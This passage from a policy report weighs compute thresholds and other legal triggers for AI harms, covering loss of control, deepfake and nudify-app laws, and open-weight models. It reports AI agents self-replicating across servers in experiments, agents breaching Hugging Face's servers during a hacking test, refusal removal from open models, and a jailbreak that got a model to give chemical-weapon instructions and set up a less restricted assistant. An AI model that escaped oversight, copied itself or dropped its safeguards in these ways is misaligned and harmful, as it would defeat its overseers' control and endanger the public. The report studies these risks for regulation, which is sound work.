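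4. Once a capable model has copied itself to other machines, shutting it down may be impossible.
5. So a duty that starts when someone gets hurt, or when the public starts using a product, starts too late.

Some experimental evidence supports the link between capability and escape. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from 0 percent for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4 in about seven months. These closed models can't access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. The results therefore measure skill at the task, and nothing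 escaped.

The risk also depends on whether a model would try to replicate unprompted, which the experiment can't show because its prompt ordered the agents to replicate. Air and colleagues cite AISI, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but not to what it will do unprompted.

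The claim that there may be no outside victim also needs qualifying, because the Hugging Face breach had one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But the public learned of it that way only because the agents entered another company's servers. If they had spent the same three days tampering with OpenAI's own monitoring software, nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to report.

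The claim about shutdown is the strongest. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, as well as saved versions from earlier in training. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a dangerous model is much easier to notice during training than afterward.

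A use-based duty can apply before any harm occurs, so the conclusion that it arrives too late is slightly too strong. For example, a law could require a safety review before a developer lets a model change the company's own code without supervision. But the regulator would first have to know which companies had such a model, and it wouldn't automatically learn of internal projects. The argument therefore supports having some early trigger that identifies the developer. Whether that trigger should be training compute depends on what else the regulator could measure in time.

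### What a regulator can measure in time

Heim and Koessler list six features in favour of training compute. The most important one for loss of control is that compute can be estimated early, because most of the alternatives become available only later.

| Possible trigger | Before training | While only the developer uses the model | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate | Known to the developer | Known to the developer |
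| Developer's AI spending | Known for past years | Known | Known |
| Results of capability tests | None yet | Available if someone runs the tests | Available |
| Number of users | None yet | Staff only | Available |
| Harm to outsiders | None yet | Visible only if it reaches them | Visible afterwards |

The number of users works well as a trigger elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify the largest online platforms. But a user threshold would miss a model that only the developer's staff use, however capable it was.

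Two of the six features look weaker in 2026 than they did in theory. One is that outsiders can check the figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer used, but not what a developer does in its own data centre. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative tests, but no one has systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide the training. Counters built into the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Until then, the reliability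 of compute reports depends on penalties, audits and whistleblowers.

The other is resistance to circumvention. Pistillo and Villalobos, summarised in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or use far more computation than usual when running the finished model. Pistillo also co-wrote *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which supports thresholds, so the list doesn't come only from opponents.

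Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is a crude measure of risk, crossing a threshold should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the government, securing the weights and testing the model. More burdensome or permanent restrictions should wait for better evidence. The EU AI Act partly follows this approach, because a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

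### GPT-5 and the shift to reinforcement learning

The most serious objection is that developers have learned to make better models with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Every earlier GPT generation had used more than the one before.

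The explanation is reinforcement learning. After pre-training, the developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts automatically, and adjusts the weights so that successful approaches become more likely. For years developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything afterwards. In late 2024 they found ways to get much larger gains from this later training, and Epoch AI estimates that the new methods reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

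Applied to a legal threshold, the same ratios look bad. Take a model that needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of later training under the old method. It is twice the usual American threshold. With the new method the total is

2 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^24 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is about a fifth of the American threshold, and still more than double the EU's. The two models would be about equally capable.

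For a while, some of the best models in the world were probably below the American threshold and above the European one. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which would put them under about 6 × 10^25. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it estimates at 3.4 × 10^25, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 but labels that figure speculative.

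That gap needn't last, because developers have been increasing reinforcement learning very quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold growth every four months, a rate that it thinks can't continue for much more than a year. If the developer in the example keeps pre-training fixed and scales the later training at that rate, then after t months the total is

2 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^24 × 10^(t/4)

and it passes 10^26 when 10^(t/4) = 40, or after about six and a half months. This only happens if the law counts the later training. Under a law that counts pre-training alone, the model stays at 2 × 10^25 forever.

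Heim and Koessler had decent grounds in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute, since later training used at most about 14 percent as much compute in the large models they knew of. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Reasoning models appeared within months, and the advice to count only pre-training no longer fits.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the company doesn't publish training compute for its recent models, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

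The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI scaling, gives a reason to think the dip is temporary. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he summarises his finding that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training or inference. If he's right, a developer who wants large further gains from reinforcement learning will have to use enormous amounts of compute, which a cumulative count will include.

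### Ability bought when the model runs

A training-compute total that includes reinforcement learning still leaves out inference compute. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and the same model usually gives better answers when the user lets it work longer. A developer can therefore raise a model's ability after training without adding to its training compute.

To judge how much this undermines a threshold, one needs an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated one from public test results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed around 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70 percent. Those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed around 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as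 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times more inference to save ten times the training compute, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude

Computation per token also depends on the model's size. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have roughly a third as many parameters if the developer divided the saving evenly between parameters and data, so each token would take about a third as much computation. The actual increase in computation could then be nearer to fivefold. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gives a rule of thumb that works out to between 10 and 100 times. A range of 5 to 100 times is about as precise as the estimate can be.

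If the figure is 25, a model trained at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, could match one trained at 10^26 by using 25 times as much inference on each answer. That's too expensive for a free chatbot but affordable for a developer who wants the best possible work on a few internal research problems. Making a 10^24 model match a 10^27 one would take 25 × 25 × 25, or more than 15,000, times the inference. Even unlimited inference probably wouldn't be enough, because scores flattened out after a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined.

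Larger models also seem to gain more from extra inference on harder tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, its score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same increase in inference. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained at least as much. Staying out of human control for weeks would presumably be more like the hard, long tasks, so training compute probably still limits that ability. The evidence comes from one set of benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and the training-compute figures for closed models are estimates. The work came from a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds.

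Judging by what is public, none of the eight laws, bills and drafts tested earlier sets a level of inference compute that triggers a duty. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked 2023 American order and the UK's non-statutory code, and likewise concluded that "none attaches an obligation to inference." That comparison leaves out the state laws and the 2026 bills. Duties can still apply while a model is running, as California's incident reports do, but only if the model is already covered.

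Ord's other report on the subject, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference at deployment from inference used inside the laboratory as part of a larger training programme. He expects heavy inference at deployment to make open-weight models somewhat less important, presumably because whoever downloads the weights would also need the chips to run them. The effects of using inference in training are less clear. For example, a developer could have a model work for a long time on each problem and train the next model on the results. The EU's compute count covers this in principle, because a recital to the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic data.

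### Small models that can copy themselves

All of this assumes that a model below the threshold couldn't itself get out of control, and that assumption is getting harder to support. Air and colleagues also tested open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 33 percent, the same rate as GPT-5.4. It ran on a single A100 chip, which costs a dollar or two an hour to rent. In a separate demonstration, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, exploiting a different security flaw each time. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

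No training-compute figure has been published for the model, but the six-operation formula from earlier shows roughly how much data it would have needed to cross each threshold. With 27 billion parameters, its pre-training would pass 10^26 FLOP only if it had learned from more than about 600 trillion tokens, some 17 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, so it is almost certainly below the American threshold. Passing the EU's threshold would take only about 60 trillion tokens, so the model is less clearly below that one, and reinforcement learning would add an unknown amount of compute. By comparison, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model that is probably above 10^26 FLOP, scored 6 percent on nearly the same test.

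The test was easy, though. Each server had one planted flaw and none of the defences a real company would use, such as firewalls or intrusion detection. The login details were where the agent could find them, and the prompt gave the target's address. A copy also needs a machine with a powerful graphics chip, and few servers on the open internet have one. Air and colleagues didn't test the search for suitable machines, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

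Other evaluations are more reassuring. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies of open-weight and closed models could persist and work in different computing environments. They reported "significant obstacles", including models losing track of what they were doing, but those models are more than a year old. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which models had to write a self-replicating "genome" whose offspring also replicated. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, two of the seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models run locally in compressed form succeeded.

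If a person launches such a model on purpose, the result is a computer worm, which rules on misuse should cover. If a small model began copying itself without instructions, that would be loss of control, and the model would have fallen below the threshold. The harm would depend on what else the model could do. Barnett accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. A 27-billion-parameter model that keeps reinstalling itself on rented servers would be an expensive nuisance, and security teams would have stronger models to help find it. But with each new generation of small models, it becomes less certain that the harm would stay limited, and no one has shown how capable a small model would have to be before it didn't.

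### Repairing the trigger

The simplest fix is to count all of the developer's own training, including reinforcement learning and the inference it uses. The EU's count already includes these steps, and California's law and the FRONTIER Act count later fine-tuning. If only the original developer's work counts, outsiders who adapt a model don't have to measure again. Another option is a separate threshold for later training. The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. MIRI's proposed international agreement is far stricter and would prohibit later training above 10^23 FLOP.

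A second repair is to set the threshold lower, leaving a margin for future improvements after pre-training. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could use a margin of about an order of magnitude. A legislature worried about the abilities of a 10^26 model would then set its threshold at 10^25, which is the EU's threshold and reportedly the one in Anthropic's draft. That threshold would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would cover the reinforcement-learning example above.

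An entity test, which applies to the company instead of the model, addresses a different weakness. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its new flagship model that year took less compute to train. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to final training runs and serving customers. A test based on one model's compute misses most of that activity, including unreleased models that might be the riskiest. A spending test would have covered OpenAI throughout.

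If a spending test does that, the best reason for the law to have a compute threshold as well is timing. Spending tests rely on a company's past accounts, so a new laboratory that had just raised several billion dollars could train a frontier model before its accounts showed the spending. A compute threshold would apply to that training run from the start, and it would give the regulator a particular model and date to ask about.

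Evaluations can then form the second stage, as Heim and Koessler intended, but their results depend heavily on the software around the model. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple setup let a 32-billion-parameter model replicate itself 70 percent of the time when it had direct access to the target machine. A developer who tests with a weak setup will get a reassuring result. Companies also change what they test for. Anthropic removed autonomous replication from one of its main safety thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. A legislature that wants these tests done should probably name them in the law.

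The Hugging Face breach shows why evaluation can't be the first trigger for security duties. OpenAI's agents got out during a test of their hacking abilities, so a law that waited for test results before requiring strong security would have required it too late. Those duties have to start with the compute threshold or the entity test, before anyone runs the evaluation.

### When a threshold stops working

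Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to be effective. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and it must not be possible to train a dangerous model below the threshold. Algorithmic progress weakens both conditions. Using a lot of compute at inference and new training methods threaten the second, and he rates algorithmic progress and new methods as almost impossible to reverse. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many separate clusters, which makes the run harder to detect.

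He is describing a much more ambitious system than any current law. Governments would ban training above a set level, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and verify each other's compliance. Missing one model can defeat such a ban. He notes that his analysis applies less directly to systems built on legal liability or company reports, which include most of the American laws and bills. If a reporting law misses one model, the government lacks information about that model but still has it for the others. So the Qwen3.6-27B result is a bigger problem for MIRI's proposal than for California's law.

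His warning about timing applies to both. He thinks nobody will get a clear signal before thresholds stop working, since no one can say in advance which abilities a model will have or reliably measure how dangerous it is. A legislature that sets a fixed threshold with no review date is assuming that someone will notice when it stops working. The self-replication tests are an inexpensive way to check, and a regulator could repeat them every few months on the best models below the threshold.

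For loss of control, a compute threshold lets a government learn which developers are about to train the largest models, before those models exist and whether or not the public will ever use them. The law can also require security measures and testing from that point. The threshold doesn't show whether a model will behave safely or how much capability extra inference will add later, and it doesn't cover small models that have become dangerous. It also doesn't stop a training run unless the law separately gives someone the power to do so. OpenAI would very likely have been above the threshold in July 2026, but its agents would still have reached Hugging Face's servers unless the duties attached to it had included better containment.

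## Choosing triggers for the harms small and open models cause

A compute threshold for the largest developers does not help victims of face-swap fraud or fake nudes. To help them, a legislature can put a duty on the person who publishes the image, the bank that sends the money, the company that sells the tool, the site that hosts the weights or the developer. A duty close to the harm, such as one on the publisher or the bank, usually applies whichever model the offender chose. A duty closer to the developer might prevent more harm, but it burdens more people who have done nothing wrong and loses most of its force once the weights are public.

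### Publishing intimate images

Congress made publication the trigger in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, so prosecutors don't have to show what software made a fake sexual image of an adult. They must show that the person is identifiable and didn't consent, that the image isn't a matter of public concern, and that the poster caused harm or meant to, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

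The Take It Down Act doesn't require prosecutors to identify the model that made an image, which saves a lot of work. James Strahler of Ohio, apparently the first person convicted under the Act, had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Among other things, he sent a woman's co-workers fake pornographic videos of her. Investigators found more than 3,000 images and videos, and working out which model had made each one would have taken months, if it was possible at all.

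Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 and later received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The length of the sentence is weak evidence about the Act because he had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. His harassment ran from December 2024 to June 2025, and only the last few weeks of it came after the Act became law.

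The Act covers someone who runs an open-weight model at home if he publishes the result or threatens to, but not someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself. The police also have to find the offender, and Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports experts' warnings that these prosecutions are getting harder. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a post by a law firm that represents victims, puts downloads of nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, at 483 million by April 2026. If one download in a thousand led to a published image, there would be 483,000 cases.

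Websites are easier to find than individual users. In June 2026 US federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. This was the first time the government had used the Act to seize a domain. Italian police had told the Americans about the site, and the Americans passed evidence to France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice.

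The Act's other half has, since May 19, 2026, required platforms to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. A valid request needs a signature, enough detail to find the image, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). The agency then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. By September it was telling victims how to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down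 your intimate images* (FTC, 2026).

This rule leads platforms to remove some lawful images by mistake, because two days is a short time to check a claim about consent, and a platform risks a fine for leaving a nonconsensual image up but nothing comparable for taking a lawful one down. These mistakes seem tolerable for intimate images, since most people can wait for a wrongly removed photo to be restored. The narrow definition matters because the same mistakes would be much worse for other material, such as political satire.

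Removed images also tend to reappear. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that the chairman asked companies to consider hashing, which gives each removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise new uploads of it. The Act doesn't require this. Someone with a generator at home can also make a new fake each time a platform removes one, and the victim then has to file another request.

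### Checking payments and identities

In the Arup case the harm happened when the employee sent the money, so the trigger closest to the harm is the payment. An employer or a bank can require anyone who asks for a large transfer to a new account to confirm it through a different channel, for example by answering a call to a number already on file. Even a perfect deepfake doesn't get past that check, and the check works the same way whether the fraudsters used inswapper, a commercial service or a talented mimic.

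A rule about payments also works against fraud that doesn't involve AI. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get an employee to send money. A language model probably wrote some of those emails, but the rule doesn't require anyone to find out which.

Lawmakers can require the checks directly or make banks pay when the checks fail. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The scheme covers individuals, small charities and very small businesses, so it would not reimburse a company like Arup. The burden on lawful users is mostly delay, since a bank may hold up a payment for a house or to a new builder while it asks questions.

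Identity checks need more thought, because some rely on a face or voice that AI can fake. If a fraudster with a laptop can prepare a live face swap in 15 minutes, as the vendor quoted earlier estimates, verifying bank customers by video gives weak protection. The duty should fall on the business that relies on the face or voice, since it can switch to a stronger method, such as a security key or a branch visit. Software that detects cloned voices may also help. Puri compares it to spam filtering, where detection and evasion have developed together for decades, so a law that named one detection tool would soon be out of date.

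Marking AI-generated media is a popular alternative, but it fits this harm badly. EU law requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their output, and the grace period for older systems ended on December 2, 2026. A company that runs a video generator on its own servers can comply, but a scammer who runs the software himself can probably remove the marking step. Even if he left it in, the mark would help only if the victim's video-call program checked for it. Filters have a related problem because, as Puri points out, the script for a phone scam may look much like the script for an honest sales call.

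The scammers' suppliers are a step further from the harm. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, or act in some other way, because some practices in ad optimization (the automatic choice of which users see an advert) may help impersonation scams. An FTC proposal from February 2024 is closer to the Haotian case. It would have extended the rule to the impersonation of individuals and covered companies that supplied goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers used them for impersonation.

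A "reason to know" standard would make it easier to win the kind of case Erin West described, which depends on what the seller knew. Haotian's marketing to scammers would be useful evidence. The standard wouldn't make it easier to collect a judgment from Chinese-speaking sellers who take cryptocurrency, and inswapper's developers could argue, with some justification, that they released a research model and never dealt with the scammers. Adding a compute test wouldn't improve any of these rules.

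### Products made for abuse

A nudify app is much easier to ban than a face-swap model because it has hardly any legitimate use. The EU's ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may put such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it there.

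The law has different tests for the companies that provide a system and for the people who use it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reprints the wording. A provider breaks the rule if the abusive material is what the system is for. It also breaks the rule if two things are true together:

1. The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical modification.
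2. The system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct any misuse that comes to light.

A user, whom the Act calls a deployer, breaks the ban only by using the system in order to make the material. For providers, an app sold for undressing photos is banned outright, while a general image generator is banned only if its safeguards are poor. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, says that a system's ability to make the material doesn't by itself trigger the ban for its provider. The ban excludes edits that expose no more of a person's body and, according to the explanatory recitals, cartoonish images.

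Safeguards are harder to maintain on open-weight models. The recitals list examples of adequate safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can do all of these. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer see what they do with them, so it can't detect abuse, and the user can delete an output filter. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the user can remove it in minutes. Cleaning the training data is harder to undo. An image generator trained without nude images can learn to produce them through further training, but this takes more work than deleting a filter.

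It therefore matters a great deal whether undoing the safeguards takes what the law calls "significant technical modification". If deleting a filter counts as significant, almost any open generator that ships with a filter is safe from the ban. If it doesn't, releasing a capable image model with open weights in the EU becomes legally risky. The European Commission has published draft guidelines, and comments are open until January 8, 2027. The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a bare model as only a component of one, so someone who uploads weights without any interface may not have placed a system on the market.

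Home use is another gap, because the AI Act exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, the exemption covers a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate on his own computer, so his case would have to be handled under national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, and many sellers of nudify apps are presumably small. A firm with €2 million in annual sales would face at most

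0.07 × €2 million = €140,000

which might be less than its profit. Enforcement is likely to depend more on the companies that distribute the apps. On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudify apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It used its powers under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. A developer whom Apple removes can come back under another name, but it has to find its customers again.

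Campaigners agree about the harm but disagree about the ban. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, strongly supports it, arguing that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly deal with how platforms spread the images. It also proposes a mandatory consent request whenever a tool depicts a real person. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the European digital-rights network EDRi, accepts that the harm is real but argues that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process, when the Act already had one for updating its list of prohibitions. It also points out that a European company may still export a system that it can't sell at home. The export criticism matters more in practice, because the people in the images don't all live in the EU.

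Britain's approach to child abuse material is harsher and simpler. The offence its government proposed in the 2025 Crime and Policing Bill covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an image generator designed for child sexual abuse images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Possession is enough, so the offence applies even to someone who never publishes or sells anything. "Adapts" covers someone who further trains an ordinary open-weight image model for this purpose. The original developer isn't liable, having made a general tool.

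A possession offence is broad, but it suits this harm because almost nobody has a lawful reason to own such a tool. The exceptions are people who check that models can't produce the material, and the government later added a route for authorised testers. The same offence for face-swapping software would criminalise film editors who use it in their work.

### Hosts, and services that run models for others

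Most people who use an altered open-weight model get it from a hosting site, so a legislature could impose a duty on those sites. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". The count of more than 29,000 mentioned earlier used a wider set of search terms. Peter Garraghan of the AI security company Mindgard told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. That may be an exaggeration, but anyone can find an abliterated version of a well-known model in a few minutes.

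Hugging Face's content policy already forbids unlawful material and sexual content published without the consent of the people it shows. The company doesn't seem to treat guardrail removal as a violation, since many models are openly advertised as uncensored. One argument for this position is that refusals also block legitimate work, as Jernite said about the benchmark. Hugging Face's own investigators had this problem when they examined the July breach.

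US law adds little. It is debatable whether Hugging Face is a covered platform under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which applies to services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and it wasn't among the 15 companies that received the chairman's letter. Even if it is covered, the Act would require it to remove intimate images, not model weights. A woman whose ex-partner has trained a model to draw her naked could use the Act to have the pictures it produces removed, but not the model.

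A legislature could close that gap with a small change requiring hosts to remove a model within a fixed time after a valid notice if its maker had built or advertised it to produce sexual images of a real person or of children. The trigger would be the host's knowledge of a particular file, so the host wouldn't have to inspect some two million models in advance. The rule would affect lawful users very little. It wouldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, and uploaders could move to a less cooperative site, but a model that is hard to find will have fewer casual users.

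If a law required hosts to remove every uncensored model, uploaders would drop the word "uncensored" from their descriptions. Hosts would then have to test whether models refuse, and compute thresholds were meant to avoid the expense of such testing. Researchers, novelists and security teams would lose access, while a determined offender could make his own uncensored copy in minutes. The Tech Against Terrorism results show that models stripped of their refusals answer dangerous questions, but not that removing them from one site would reduce attacks. There's little sign so far that plotters use them.

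Unlike a site that only hosts a model's files, a service that runs the model for other people sees their requests. Hugging Face's hosted service ran the model that LameHug queried, so it could have left the malware without a model by cutting off access. A duty on such services to keep records for a period, respond to abuse reports and close accounts would apply whether the weights were open or closed. Keeping records reduces users' privacy, so a drafter should make the period short. The duty can't help with the exposed servers that Symantec's attack agent looked for, whose owners didn't know that strangers were using them.

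OpenAI's failure to contact the police about the alleged shooting plot suggests a possible duty to report credible threats to life that staff have already identified. This duty would apply to the commercial products that appear in nearly all the known cases, but not to the man with the altered Llama model. The only trigger in his case is the ordinary crime of preparing an attack.

Congress has bills that would address hacking through lawsuits. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Victims would have to find an operator before suing him, which the Symantec case suggests would be hard. Suing the developer of an open-weight model that a stranger has modified raises the question of how much the developer should have foreseen. Gomes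 notes that liability gives companies an incentive to be careful but does little about people who aren't in business.

### Software made to bypass safety controls

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed the SAFE AI Act, part of a wider AI framework he released in July 2026. It would create a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing and verifying AI models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Crowell & Moring notes that Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee in the new Congress, so the proposal could get a hearing.

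American copyright law offers a precedent for regulating tools by their purpose. Since 1998 it has been illegal to traffic in tools made mainly to break the digital locks on films and music. The government reviews exemptions every three years, and security researchers had to fight for theirs. The ban kept the tools out of ordinary shops but did not end copying.

For AI, the trigger would be supplying a bypass tool, and the duty would fall on whoever wrote or distributed it. A program that only removes refusals from a downloaded model is plainly meant to bypass a safety control. But much guardrail removal doesn't need special software. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can undo a model's safeguards within minutes, as Gomes reports. The program that does the training is the same one a hospital would use to adapt a model to medical notes, so a ban based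 on the software's intended purpose wouldn't cover it.

It is also unclear whether a stripped model counts as bypass software or as the result of using it. If Warner's text doesn't cover the models, it would ban the scripts used to strip them but not the thousands of stripped models already on Hugging Face.

A broad ban would need exemptions for companies that do work like Mindgard's, and for anyone who publishes the methods so that other developers can defend against them. Mindgard's researchers jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and persuading it that it was in a test environment. The model then produced instructions for making chemical weapons, and later set up a second assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. The work took a week, and Mindgard says it alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back.

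The proposal would be easier to justify if it required intent to help commit a crime. It would then cover a person who sells an altered model to extremists for $14.88, but not a researcher. However, this requirement would make the proposal less useful against people who give the tools away without asking questions, who are probably the majority.

### Restricting open weights

A legislature might conclude that the weights shouldn't be public. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because anyone can bypass them. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness makes advanced AI more widely available, lets outsiders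 find and fix vulnerabilities, and gives defenders tools comparable to those attackers have.

Anthropic didn't sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post arguing that open weights are at least as likely to hinder work on safeguards as to help it, CBS News reported. That position fits with Anthropic's having used its own servers to catch the misuse of Claude related to biological weapons. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people buy to run open ones.

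The Hugging Face breach is the best concrete evidence for the letter. Closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wouldn't help the investigators, but open-weight models did. The company needed the answer quickly, so a closed developer's appeals process wouldn't have helped much. But this is a single case, and closed developers could address the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less. The models that helped were also Chinese, so an American ban on releasing weights wouldn't have removed them, though a ban on using them would have.

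Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes people towards unmonitored channels. He reports that only 39 countries have public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so for much of the world a small downloadable model is the realistic way to use AI without sending data abroad. His evidence for the displacement is mostly about chips, such as a US case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia hardware. It's reasonable to expect the same with model weights, which are far easier to smuggle, but that is an inference.

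His own proposal is to build controls into the hardware, so that chips could verify what they run. This might work for large training runs, but it comes too late for the harms discussed here, because Puri estimates that ten second-hand V100s, which have no such controls, could run any of his simulated campaigns.

Banning future releases of open-weight models would do little to prevent fraud and sexual deepfakes, because Inswapper, Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1 8B are already public. Restrictions matter more for abilities that are still spreading, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, where a delay of a few months gives defenders time to fix them. A rule for that purpose could require tests before the release of the most capable open models and exempt the small ones.

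### A lower compute threshold for biology

The 2023 executive order is the one prominent case in which a government lowered the compute threshold for a dangerous subject. It set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA or protein sequences), a thousand times below its general threshold. These models had the same reporting duties as the largest models.

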